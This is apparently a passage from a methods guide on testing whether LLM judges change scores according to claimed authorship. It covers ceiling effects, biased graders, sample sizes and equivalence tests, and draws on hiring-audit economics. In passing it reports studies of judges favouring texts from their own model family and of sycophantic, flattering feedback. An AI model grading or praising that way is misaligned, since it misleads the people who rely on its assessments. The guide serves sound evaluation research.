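The other remedies also apply to the repaired pair. "I wrote this one" and "They wrote this one" provide a second wording, and the sentence can come after the essay in half of the calls. Every essay should appear in every version, because if the stronger essays happened to be labeled "mine", the test would have the same flaw as the early audits that gave their two groups of applicants different qualifications. With three labels (including the placebo), two wordings and two positions, each essay needs 12 versions.

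Even a coin toss may not remove every inference. Dafoe and colleagues used a scenario in which an employer assigned free childcare places by lottery, and people who read that they had won a place still viewed the firm differently from those who read that they had lost. They may have taken winning as a sign that the firm offered many places. So the researcher should still ask the judge, in separate calls, how experienced each essay's author is. If it rates the other trainee as more experienced, the prompt could add that both started in the same week.

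## Can the rating scale or the grader create a false effect?

Researchers infer the judge's opinion from a verdict, a score on a scale that stops at 10, or another model's reading of the judge's comments. Any of these can show a label effect or an interaction that isn't in the judge's opinion, even when the two prompts differ by a single word.

### Equal averages, different pass rates

James Heckman and Peter Siegelman described one such problem in a 1993 critique of hiring audits. Suppose an employer calls back every applicant whose overall quality seems to exceed a cut-off. The researcher controls only the part of that quality shown in the application, but the employer also responds to other things, including guesses about what the application leaves out. If this uncontrolled part has the same average in two groups but varies more in one of them, the groups will receive callbacks at different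 rates, even though the employer prefers neither.

Suppose the cut-off is 1 and the uncontrolled part averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 1.5 in group B. An applicant whose observed quality is 0 then passes only if the uncontrolled part exceeds 1.

| Observed quality | Group A passes | Group B passes | Apparent bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 16% | 25% | 9 points in favour of B |
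| 1 | 50% | 50% | None |
| 2 | 84% | 75% | 9 points in favour of A |

Unusually good and unusually bad impressions are both more common in group B. Weak applicants pass only if they make an unusually good impression, so an audit that used only weak applications would find discrimination against A. Strong applicants fail only if they make an unusually bad one, so an audit that used only strong applications would find discrimination against B.

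The same thing can happen when a language model approves or rejects texts. The texts are identical under both labels, so they can't differ in hidden qualities, but the label can change how widely the judge's assessments vary, as it did in Popov's data.

A judge that follows Bayes' rule would behave this way if it believed one group of authors was more consistent than another. Suppose professors' and students' texts both average 6 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for professors and 1.5 for students, and the judge's reading has noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a text reads as an 8, the judge should estimate its quality at 6.4 if a professor wrote it and 7.4 if a student did, because professors write texts that good less often. With a pass mark of 7, only the student passes. If a text reads as a 4, the estimates are 5.6 for a professor and 4.6 for a student, so with a pass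 mark of 5, only the professor passes.

The hiring test by Gao and colleagues recorded only approvals and rejections, so GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 percentage points could in principle come from ratings that vary more for one group, rather than from higher average ratings for candidates with white-sounding names. Comparing the gap for weak and strong profiles would help separate these explanations, since a difference in spread alone should favour one group among weak profiles and the other among strong ones.

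### Neumark's correction

In 2012 the economist David Neumark showed how to separate spread from preference when a study includes applications of different quality. In the simplest version,

pass rate = Φ((quality + d − cut-off) / s).

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, d is the label's effect on perceived quality, and s is the spread of the uncontrolled part. Group A is the reference, with d = 0 and s = 1. Group B's pass rates at two quality levels are enough to work out both d and s, but a pass rate at only one level is not.

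In the table, A's pass rates of 16% and 84% correspond to −1 and +1 on the bell curve, a rise of 2. B's rates of 25% and 75% correspond to −0.67 and +0.67, a rise of 1.33. The same improvement in quality moves B only two thirds as far, so B's spread is 1.5 times A's. Both groups reach a pass rate of 50% at a quality of 1, so d is zero and there is no bias.

Now suppose the employer marks B down by 0.3. B's pass rates become 19% at quality 0 and 68% at quality 2. At quality 0, B still passes more often than A, so a study of weak applicants would wrongly show a bias in B's favor. The correction would reveal the bias against B, because B now needs a quality of 1.3 to pass half the time.

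The correction assumes that employers give both groups equal credit for quality. If an employer gave B's applicants only two thirds of the credit for each improvement, their pass rates would rise as slowly as they do with a wider spread. That would be a bias, but the correction would treat it as a harmless difference in spread. Neumark suggested a partial check for studies that vary several qualifications. A wider spread should weaken the effect of every qualification by the same proportion, whereas an employer who discounts degrees held by B's applicants may still give full credit for their work experience. The correction also assumes a bell curve and needs qualifications that noticeably change the pass rate.

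Bertrand and Mullainathan had sent out stronger and weaker résumés, so Neumark could apply the correction to their data. He still found evidence of discrimination against Black applicants.

A researcher testing a language model can create the quality levels directly, for instance by planting zero, two or four errors in each proof and running every version under both author labels. It's often simpler to ask for a score in a separate call, because a change in the spread of scores doesn't affect their average as long as they stay away from the ends of the scale. If the judge will give pass/fail verdicts in practice, the pass rates at each quality level are still worth reporting, because failing harms an author whatever the cause.

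Converting scores into passes and failures afterwards brings back the problem of the cut-off. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had models score 597 clock drawings from a test for cognitive impairment on a scale from 0 to 5, where 3 or below counts as impaired. The models' average errors were similar, at 0.67 points for GPT-5 and 0.75 for GPT-5.4, but GPT-5 passed 81% of the unimpaired drawings and GPT-5.4 passed only 45%. Many of those drawings deserved a 4, so a judge that scores them one point too low reverses the verdict. A label that shifts scores slightly could have a similarly large effect on pass rates if many texts score just above the cut-off.

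### Scores that can't go any higher

Suppose a label adds 1 point to a judge's opinion of every text. On a scale that ends at 10, a weak text rises from 6 to 7, but a strong one can rise only from 9.5 to 10. The measured label effects are 1 and 0.5, which gives an interaction of 0.5 even though the judge treated both texts alike. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the judge is too generous to weak work by favoured authors, and so likely to miss their mistakes. The average measured effect is also too small, at 0.75 instead of 1.

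This ceiling effect starts well below 10 if the judge's opinion varies between repetitions. The table assumes a standard deviation of 1, counts any opinion above 10 as a 10, and ignores rounding.

| Average opinion without the label | Average score without the label | Average score with the label | Label effect in the scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 6.00 | 7.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 7.99 | 8.92 | 0.93 |
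| 9 | 8.92 | 9.60 | 0.68 |
| 9.5 | 9.30 | 9.80 | 0.50 |

All the average scores are below 10, so the problem isn't visible from the averages alone. Counting how often the judge gives the top score is a better check. For the strongest text, the judge gives the top score 31% of the time without the label and 69% of the time with it.

The bottom of the scale causes a similar distortion, called a floor effect, in which a penalty looks smaller for weak texts because their scores can't fall much further. Rounding to whole numbers can also make equal changes in a judge's underlying rating look different. A rise from 7.3 to 7.6 moves the score from 7 to 8, while a rise from 7.0 to 7.3 leaves it at 7.

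*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) measures how often such interactions appear when simulated answers, in which the underlying effects simply add, are rounded to a rating scale. A test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time did so significantly more often in 19 of 20 settings. The paper argues that these aren't errors by the test, because the interactions do exist in the rounded answers. That seems right, so a researcher has to decide whether to ask about the scores or about the judge's opinion of the work. The interaction is false only as a claim about that opinion. If a competition adds up the scores, the strong author in the first example really does gain only half a point from the label.

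A judge may use only part of the scale. All the language models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave too few 0s and 5s and too many middling scores. GPT-5 still did this after it was shown 30 scored drawings, five for each score. If a judge almost never gives more than 4 out of 5, a text with a 4 is already at the ceiling. The ceiling can also affect one judge but not another. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring based on 110,571 calls, measures a judge's severity separately from its reliability. A lenient judge may give most good essays a 10 while a strict one ranks them the same way but scores them from 6 to 8. Only the lenient judge's scores would then show a false interaction.

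### Keeping the ceiling out of the result

The simplest remedy is to use texts whose scores are well away from both ends of the range the judge actually uses, though the result then applies only to middling texts. To avoid regression to the mean, the researcher should select the texts using one set of blind scores and measure the label effect using new scores. Another option is to rewrite the scoring instructions so that 10 means the best published work in the field, which may lower the scores of good student essays to 7. A scale from 1 to 100 helps only if the judge uses the additional values.

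If the test needs strong texts, the researcher can at least check whether the effect remains without them. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) does this in a study of how prior scores affect judges on a scale that ends at 5. Scores fell, with some sign of a larger drop for work near the top. Away from the ceiling, the average drop was still 0.23 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.34), so the ceiling can't fully explain the effect.

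A Tobit model, a type of statistical regression, can also correct for the scale's upper limit. It treats a 10 as "10 or more" and uses the pattern of the other scores to estimate how far above 10 the opinions would have gone. *The As-If Machine* (2026) applied one to a survey of people's attitudes to policy. On a question about spending to reduce a risk, the treatment raised the share of people giving the highest answer from 3.8% to 10.7%. The estimated effect was 0.49 standard deviations with ordinary regression and 0.53 with Tobit, so the ceiling had lowered the estimate only slightly. The correction would matter more for a judge that gives a third of essays full marks, but it would also be less reliable, because it would depend more on the assumption that opinions follow a bell curve. A standard Tobit model also assumes that the spread of opinions is the same under both labels, which Heckman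 and Siegelman warned against taking for granted.

An ordinal model uses the order of the scores without assuming that the step from 6 to 7 is as large as the step from 9 to 10. *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (2020) defines an effect as the change in the probability of a given answer, or of that answer or any higher one. A researcher could report how much a label raises the chance of a score of at least 7, at least 8, and so on. A ten-point scale has nine such effects, and a single pass mark measures only one of them.

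Pass rates have a similar problem because they can't go above 100%. Suppose a label raises the pass rate from 50% to 60% for weak texts and from 90% to 93.1% for strong ones. In percentage points, the effect is about three times as large for the weak texts. But the odds of passing rise by half for both, from 1 to 1.5 for weak texts and from 9 to 13.5 for strong ones, so there is no interaction when the effect is measured as a ratio of odds. *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios* (2025), a review of methods for limited outcomes, recommends logit models, which work with odds, for yes-or-no outcomes and fractions.

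Odds aren't always the right scale either, so an interaction is more convincing if it appears on several scales. In an example from outside authorship testing, *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 17% to 62% on an easy set of cases and from 57% to 66% on a more realistic set. The paper compares these gains in percentage points, in log-odds, and as the share of remaining errors removed, and the gain on the easy set was clearly larger on all three.

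It is also hard to attribute an interaction to a ceiling if the label raises the scores of weak texts and lowers those of strong ones, because a ceiling can shrink a positive effect to zero but can't make it negative. If the outcome is a pass rate, however, a change in the spread of scores can reverse the effect.

### When a second model grades the comments

Many tests of flattery use a grader, usually another language model, to turn a judge's written comments into numbers. Feedback positivity depends on such a grader. The grader's score may reflect a comment's tone when the researcher cares about its content.

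Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, changed the tone of comments while trying to keep the content fixed. They used posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing those where the top human comment said the poster had. GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model, rewrote each comment to be more receptive, meaning more willing to engage with the other person's view, for example by acknowledging it, hedging, and stressing agreement. The rewritten comments were 1.50 standard deviations more receptive than the originals, and 97.9% kept the verdict.

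The researchers scored the comments on four common signs of "social" sycophancy: positivity, validation, indirectness, and acceptance of the poster's framing. The rewritten comments scored much higher, although nearly all still told the poster they were in the wrong.

In another experiment, 200 people compared original replies with receptive versions. On a seven-point scale, they rated the rewritten human comments 1.50 points higher than the originals and the rewritten model replies 0.13 points higher. These ratings are weak evidence that the rewrites weren't flattering, because people often like flattery. The rewrites also kept the original verdicts, which is better evidence, but a verdict of "in the wrong" covers both "you were cruel" and "you could have handled this better." If some rewrites made the criticism milder as well as kinder, a higher sycophancy score may be partly justified.

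A judge may list the same faults and give the same score under both authorship labels but phrase its comments more gently for a user who wrote the essay. A grader that measures positivity would count this gentler wording as flattery. To separate the two, the grader can be asked whether the comment mentions the planted error, whether it recommends submitting the essay, and how warm it is. Isley and colleagues also found that a model's tone can change separately from its deference. When they first anchored a model to its own independent judgment, they could make its replies much more receptive without making them more deferential.

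### Errors that differ between the labels

A grader can be accurate overall and still create an effect if it makes different mistakes under each label. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the exact size of the distortion for a grader that answers yes or no. For each condition, let p be the true share of yes cases, α the share of true no cases that the grader marks yes, and β the share of true yes cases that it marks no. The grader's net error in that condition is

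b = α(1 − p) − βp,

and the measured difference between two conditions is the true difference plus the difference between their values of b.

Suppose 30% of the judge's comments overpraise the essay, whether it is labeled as the user's or a colleague's. The grader misses a tenth of these comments under both labels. It also wrongly flags 5% of the fair comments under the colleague label, and 20% under the user label because the comments there sound warmer. Then b is 0.5 percentage points for the colleague label and 11 for the user label, and the test shows a label effect of 10.5 points when the true effect is zero.

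If the grader's error rates were the same under both labels, its errors could shrink a real effect but couldn't create a false one. For example, with α and β both at 10%, a true gap of 40 points would appear as 32.

Crayton found a distortion of this kind in a study of six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, both from 2026. The models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, then received a follow-up message. An automatic scorer, which combined fixed rules with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, flagged replies that made unsupported claims. Its overall F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. These two rates come from only 38 and 21 replies, and the differences between prompts weren't statistically significant.

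Better evidence comes from 300 matched cases, in which the same model answered the same question under different follow-ups. When an automatic scorer graded the replies, expressing confidence in the model's knowledge seemed to raise the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points over a neutral request to reconsider. When Mistral Large 3 regraded the same replies, the increase was 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.2 to 7.8. Regrading by a third model, MiniMax M3, also gave an increase of 2.3 points. No person graded the replies, but if these two models were right, the automatic scorer produced most of the apparent effect.

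Another comparison still showed an increase after regrading. When the message also insisted that the invented thing existed and asked for a direct answer, the increase fell from 11.3 to 7.0 points, and the regraded interval excluded zero.

Two graders can agree almost perfectly on which models are worst and still produce different estimates of an effect. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether chatbots encourage users to become attached to them, and compares each chatbot's replies with its replies in control conversations. Two graders ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. But the second grader rarely gave a 0, so its average score for the control conversations was 1.21, compared with 0.29 for the first. The higher control scores left less room for a difference. Switching from the first grader to the second reduced the number of significant comparisons from 22 of 24 to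 12, and made the estimated effects for both Claude models negative.

A grader's general strictness can also look like favouritism. *Identity-cued scoring asymmetry in LLM verification of realist CMO extraction* (Søfteland, Kvernebo and Bhatti-Søfteland, 2026) studied models that checked information other models had extracted from research. The graders seemed to treat work from their own model family differently. This difference was clearly larger than the variation between repeated gradings for three of the five models whose work was checked, but the researchers couldn't separate it from that variation for Claude and Codex. The researchers recommend adjusting for each grader's strictness and measuring the variation in its repeated gradings before calling such a difference favouritism.

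A grader that can see "I wrote this" in the judge's prompt might also react to the label itself. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six models rate the same answers with and without other people's views on the question. Seeing those views changed the ratings, in opposite directions for different models. The grader should therefore see only the comment, with phrases like "your essay" and "your colleague's essay" both changed to "the essay".

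The grader may also need a description of the error planted in the essay, which would make it much easier to judge whether a comment mentions that error. When Guerra and colleagues gave their models the correct answer, the models gave high ratings to 97.5% of the answers known to be right, compared with only 73.3% when they withheld it.

To check a grader for an authorship test, a researcher could have people read the comments on the same hundred essays under both labels, without knowing which label applied, and answer the grader's questions. The researcher would then compare the label effect in the people's answers with the effect in the grader's answers. Correcting the grader's figures with error rates from a small separate sample is less useful. When Crayton tried this on the effect that remained after regrading, the corrected estimate was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

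## How many texts, labels and repetitions does a test need?

If a researcher ran the same authorship test twice, the average label effect would differ slightly, because scores vary between repetitions. It would also change with different texts, label wordings or judges. Extra repetitions are the easiest thing to add, but they only average out the first kind of variation.

### Calls, texts, wordings and judges

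Setting a model's temperature (the setting that controls its randomness) to zero doesn't stop its answers from varying between identical calls. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on the same comparisons at temperature zero. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped between 5% and 10%, mostly on close comparisons.

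A low temperature can even make a test less precise. Suppose a judge passes one essay 60% of the time and another 40%. At temperature zero, it may always pass the first and never the second, which widens the difference from 20 points to 100. For this reason, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises averaging repeated calls without changing the temperature.

The relative importance of the other sources of variation depends on the task. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variation in safety ratings, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Those figures describe the ratings themselves, whereas a paired test measures the difference between ratings of the same text under two labels. A harsh judge marks the text down under both labels, so its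 harshness cancels out, and only differences in how judges respond to the label remain. Since researchers usually pick their judges deliberately, the simplest policy is to report each judge's label effect separately.

### More texts or more repetitions?

For one judge and one wording of each label, two numbers determine the precision of the test. Let t be the standard deviation of the true label effect across texts, and s the standard deviation of a single score around the judge's average for that text and label. With r repetitions per label, the average score under each label has a noise variance of s²/r, so the difference between two such averages has 2s²/r. Over n texts,

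variance of the mean label effect = (t² + 2s²/r) / n.

The square root of this is the standard error. Miller gives a slightly more general version for comparing two models on the same questions. The minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), which is how large an effect must be to have an 80% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level.

Here are four ways to spend 1,200 calls when t = 0.2 and s = 0.3:

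| Texts | Repetitions per label | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 150 | 0.101 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.048 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.026 | 0.07 |
| 600 | 1 | 0.019 | 0.05 |

The minimum detectable effect in the first row is too low, because the researcher also has to estimate t from only four texts. Allowing for that, it is about 0.4.

Writing C for the total number of calls, 2nr, shows why more texts always help:

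variance = t²/n + 4s²/C.

The noise from calls depends only on the total number of calls, however the researcher divides them between texts and repetitions. Only adding texts reduces the noise from texts. With four texts and a standard deviation of 0.2 between texts, even a million repetitions can't bring the standard error below 0.2/√4, or 0.1.

Repetitions are still worthwhile when texts are expensive, for example because examiners have to mark each one. If preparing a text costs as much as c calls, the best number of repetitions per label is (s/t) × √c. With t and s as above, that is six repetitions if a text costs as much as 16 calls, and 15 if it costs as much as 100. Repetitions also help more when s is large compared with t. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found this to be typical when researchers compare two models on the same questions, so averaging several answers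 per question can greatly increase the power of such comparisons.

If the effect also varies between wordings with a standard deviation of w, this variation adds about w²/m to the variance of the estimate when the test uses m pairs of wordings. With a single pair and w = 0.1, the standard error can't fall below 0.1, however many texts there are.

If half the texts are weak and half are strong, detecting a difference in the label's effect between the two groups (an interaction) takes four times as many texts as detecting an average effect of the same size. This is because the difference between the two label effects has twice the standard error of the overall average. Making a weak and a strong version of every text usually reduces the number needed, because the two versions of each text can then be compared directly.

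A small pilot can estimate t and s. Suppose a researcher tests 20 texts with five repetitions per label, which takes 200 calls. Repetitions with the same text and label have a standard deviation of s = 0.3, and the 20 measured label effects have a variance of 0.076. Noise between calls accounts for 2 × 0.3²/5 = 0.036 of that variance. The remaining 0.04 is t², so t is about 0.2.

### Four documents and 10,944 scores

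Nearly all the calls in Popov's first study were repetitions. Three judges (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) scored four documents under six filenames: "Document" alone, and "Document" followed by "from Sergey", "from Chen", "from ChatGPT", "from Claude" or "from Gemini". Each judge scored each document 152 times under each filename, for a total of 4 × 6 × 152 = 3,648 scores per judge.

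The number 152 came from a power calculation. In a pilot with another model, Ling 3.0 Flash, single scores had a standard deviation of 0.536 after allowing for the document and label. Popov wanted a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points between two names, which requires

2 × 0.536² × (1.96 + 1.28)² / 0.1² ≈ 604 calls per name.

That is 151 for each of the four documents. Popov's figure is 152, probably because 0.536 is rounded. The calculation treats every call as a separate piece of evidence, so it has no term for t.

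The average effects were small. Compared with the average for the plain filename and "Sergey", the three AI names lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's scores by 0.09 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 0.20, and raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 0.12. The effects on individual documents were often larger and sometimes went in opposite directions. Sonnet scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename credited Claude than when it credited a rival, but it scored the book excerpt 0.56 lower, the chess article 0.49 lower and the teaching assignment 0.09 lower.

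Those four effects average −0.10, and Popov reports a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to −0.06, which suggests that Sonnet is slightly biased against its own name. But the effects have a standard deviation of 0.60, so if the documents are a sample of those Sonnet might judge, the standard error is 0.60/√4 = 0.30. With only four documents, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side of the average, from about −1.1 to 0.9.

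Both intervals are correct, but the narrow one applies only to Sonnet scoring the same four documents again. The wide one applies to other documents of the same kind, which are usually what people want to know about. Popov says the standard adjustment for related scores wasn't possible with so few documents.

### Texts as a random factor

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) credits the psychologist Herbert Clark with describing this problem in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", the mistake of analysing an experiment as if its particular words or sentences were the only ones of interest. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) makes the same point about experiments that show people photographs of a few Black faces and a few white faces and draw conclusions about race.

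The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model that treats texts as random draws from a larger population. The model needs a random slope, which lets the label effect vary from text to text. If only the average score can vary, the model allows for some texts being better than others but still assumes that the label affects them all equally. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends adding random slopes where the effect of a condition may vary between items. In a simple paired test, it's enough to average the repetitions, calculate one label effect per text and run an ordinary t-test on those effects.

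### Ninety more texts

Popov then ran a second study with 90 texts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models each wrote one text for each of 30 briefs, on subjects such as Brexit, espresso and Welsh folk tales. The same three judges scored every text 12 times under each of eight filenames, for 25,920 scores. The two new filenames added "v2" and "from Catherine".

This lets us check how well the first study predicted the second. The table shows how much higher or lower the judges scored texts with AI names than texts with human names. The first study's figures are calculated from its published results, with one interval using calls as the unit and another using documents.

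| Judge | First study | 95% interval, calls | 95% interval, documents | Second study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.15 | −0.16 to −0.14 | −0.27 to −0.04 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.03 | 0.00 to 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.21 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.22 | −0.24 to −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.11 | −0.13 |

The second study's estimates for all three judges fall outside the narrow intervals and inside the wide ones, so a reader who relied on the narrow intervals would have been wrong about every judge. Some of the change may have another cause, since AI models wrote the new texts and Catherine was a new name.

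With 90 texts, Popov could also estimate each judge's persistent share, which is the part of the variance in label effects that is common to all texts. It was 64% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 63% for Gemini 4 Argon and 18% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so a filename's effect on Sonnet depended mostly on the text it was attached to. The four original documents had given similar but very uncertain estimates. Sonnet's was 19%, with an interval from 10% to 88%, compared with 13% to 26% in the second study.

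The second study also separated the effect of real authorship from the effect of the label. With no name in the filename, GPT-6.1 Sol scored texts by OpenAI's model 0.34 points higher than expected from the judge's general harshness and the quality of that model's writing. Gemini 4 Argon scored Google's texts 0.55 higher, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored Anthropic's 0.28 lower. The label had a smaller effect. Labeling a text from the judge's own family with that family's name instead of a rival's raised the score by 0.16 points for Argon and only 0.02 for the other two judges.

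Popov counted 30 briefs, not 90 texts, as the independent units because the three texts written for each brief share a subject, so a label may affect them in similar ways. Ignoring such clusters can make a result look much more certain than it is. Miller found that accounting for the passages tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Researchers who resample the data to estimate uncertainty should therefore draw whole clusters, as recommended in *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models. In a test like Popov's, each cluster would be a brief with all its texts and repetitions.

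### When the verdict is yes or no

If the judge passes or fails each text, the standard analysis is McNemar's test. It uses only the pairs in which the verdict changes with the label. Let b be the number of texts that pass only under label A, and c the number that pass only under label B. If the label makes no difference, b and c should be about equal, and

(b − c)² / (b + c)

exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo in the hiring test by Gao and colleagues, b was 953 and c was 443. This gives 510²/1,396, or 186, so chance is a very unlikely explanation if the pairs are independent. When b + c is below about 25, an exact calculation based on coin tosses is safer.

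The number of pairs a test needs depends on the net change d and the share f of verdicts that flip in either direction. For 80% power, it is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × f / d².

Suppose 8% of texts pass only under label A and 4% only under label B. Then f is 12%, d is 4 points, and the test needs 7.85 × 0.12/0.04², or about 590 pairs. The same net change can require far fewer or far more:

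| Pass only under A | Pass only under B | Verdicts that flip | Pairs needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1% | 6% | 290 |
| 8% | 4% | 12% | 590 |
| 17% | 13% | 30% | 1,470 |
| 27% | 23% | 50% | 2,450 |

*Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies* (Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson, 2016) explains this for audits of employers, using data from an experiment on arrest records and hiring. Power depends on the share of pairs that get the same response as well as the share that get different responses, and it falls as the share of differing pairs rises. Researchers rarely know these shares in advance, so they can easily plan an audit that is too small.

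Matching helps more when texts that pass under one label also tend to pass under the other. If half of all texts passed and the two verdicts were unrelated, half of the pairs would flip. The test would then need 2,450 pairs, or 4,900 calls, as many as a test that used different texts for each label. When 12% of pairs flip, the matched test needs 1,180 calls.

Some flips are unrelated to the label. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges changed about 14% of their verdicts on average even though the responses were unchanged. Such flips largely cancel out in the net change, but they increase the number of pairs needed. Judging each text several times under each label reduces this problem. The researcher can then use the formula for scores to compare each text's pass rates between labels, because counting repetitions of the same text as separate pairs would violate the assumptions of McNemar's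 test.

A researcher who reports the share of verdicts that changed in either direction has to subtract the changes that happen at random. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, estimated these by running the same prompt three times and measuring how often the verdicts differed. Rewording a safety policy without changing its meaning flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond this baseline.

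Vuolo and colleagues describe two extensions of McNemar's test. Cochran's Q test compares more than two labels, and the Stuart–Maxwell test handles verdicts with more than two categories, such as accept, revise and reject.

### Testing many labels at once

Six filenames make 15 possible pairs, so testing every pair with three judges takes 45 tests. If no label had any effect and the tests were independent, 45 tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 90% of the time.

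Popov limited the first study to five planned comparisons for each judge, 15 in all, and used Holm's correction. The published results are consistent with applying the correction to each comparison separately, across the three judges. This method sorts the three p-values (the probability of so large a difference if there were no effect) from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05, and the procedure stops at the first failure. The software described in *evalci* corrects across every comparison the researcher ran, including any that might otherwise be left out of the report.

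Correcting for multiple tests doesn't fix p-values that were too small to begin with. In Popov's first study, 13 of 15 comparisons remained significant after Holm's correction. But when recalculated from the published effects with the four documents as the unit, only two of the 95% intervals exclude zero, even before correction. Four documents are too few to establish most of the effects. The others may still be real, since the second study found lower scores for AI names with all three judges.

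### Showing that there is no effect

A non-significant result may only mean that the test was too small. To support a claim that a label doesn't matter, a researcher has to choose the smallest effect worth caring about in each direction and show that the true effect probably lies between these two bounds. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a simple way to do this with two one-sided tests, one against each bound. Both tests are significant at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between the bounds.

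Combining this with an ordinary significance test gives four possible outcomes. Popov's studies contain an example of each, if 0.1 points is the smallest effect that matters. The intervals are calculated from the published figures, with briefs or documents as the unit of analysis.

| Comparison | Judge | 90% interval | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own name or a rival's, on own family's texts | Gemini 4 Argon | 0.12 to 0.19 | An effect that matters |
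| Same | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.01 to 0.03 | A real effect, too small to matter |
| Same | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.02 to 0.06 | No effect large enough to matter |
| "Chen" or the average of "Sergey" and no name, four documents | Gemini 4 Argon | −0.22 to 0.20 | Undetermined |

The last two comparisons are both non-significant, but only Sonnet's result supports a claim of no meaningful effect. Argon's average was −0.01, but it came from four documents, so a bias of 0.2 points in either direction is still possible.

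An equivalence test usually needs slightly more data than a test for an effect of the same size. With t = 0.2, s = 0.3 and six repetitions, detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 55 texts. If the true effect is zero, ruling out effects of 0.1 or more takes about 60 texts, and ruling out effects of 0.05 or more takes about 240.

The researcher should set the bounds before seeing the results, because almost any result is "equivalent" if the bounds are wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the narrowest bounds that its data could support and calls them exclusion bounds, not proof of equivalence. It treats one result, with bounds of ±0.43, as inconclusive because an effect that large would matter.

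*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) shows how much conclusions can vary within one audit. None of its 36 planned comparisons of demographic groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the gap in callbacks was −0.2 percentage points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2, so any real gap was probably small. In lending and triage, the audit could neither detect nor rule out a penalty of the size in question. The audit also planted effects of known size and recovered them reliably only when they were larger than those in dispute.

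### Fixing the plan in advance

A researcher can try dozens of labels, prompts and judges in an afternoon and report whichever combination gives the clearest result. Messing cites research in which choosing the model and prompt to suit a conclusion could reverse the direction of 68% of significant effects.

Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data, makes this harder. For an authorship test, the plan should list the texts or the rule for choosing them, the exact wording of each label, the judges, the number of repetitions and the main comparison. It should also state the unit of analysis, the smallest effect that matters and what happens to invalid replies. A pilot can come first, as long as its texts don't also count as evidence in the main test.

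A researcher can still follow up a surprising result. Popov had not planned to compare the label effects document by document in the first study, and reported that analysis as exploratory. The second study then registered the variation between texts as a question and measured it on new texts. It also registered the prediction that each judge would favour its own family's writing when the filename gave no name, but that prediction was wrong for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

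## Does a result hold for other question formats, models and real use?

Researchers measure a label effect with one question format, a few versions of a few models, and a prompt written for the test. A result has external validity if it also holds outside the conditions that produced it. Economists have long argued about the external validity of hiring audits, and researchers now have a similar argument about language models. Most of the language model tests in that argument use an applicant's name to signal race or gender, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of a claimed author.

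### The average employer and the one an applicant meets

Besides warning about unequal spread, Heckman (1998) argued in *Detecting Discrimination* that hiring audits survey the average firm, while the marginal firm determines the level of discrimination in the market. The marginal firm is the most prejudiced one that Black workers would have to work for if all of them are to find jobs. Suppose 30 out of 100 employers never call back Black applicants, and the other 70 treat everyone alike. An audit of all 100 will find a large gap. But if the 70 have enough vacancies, and Black applicants know which employers they are, few will deal with the 30 that discriminate.

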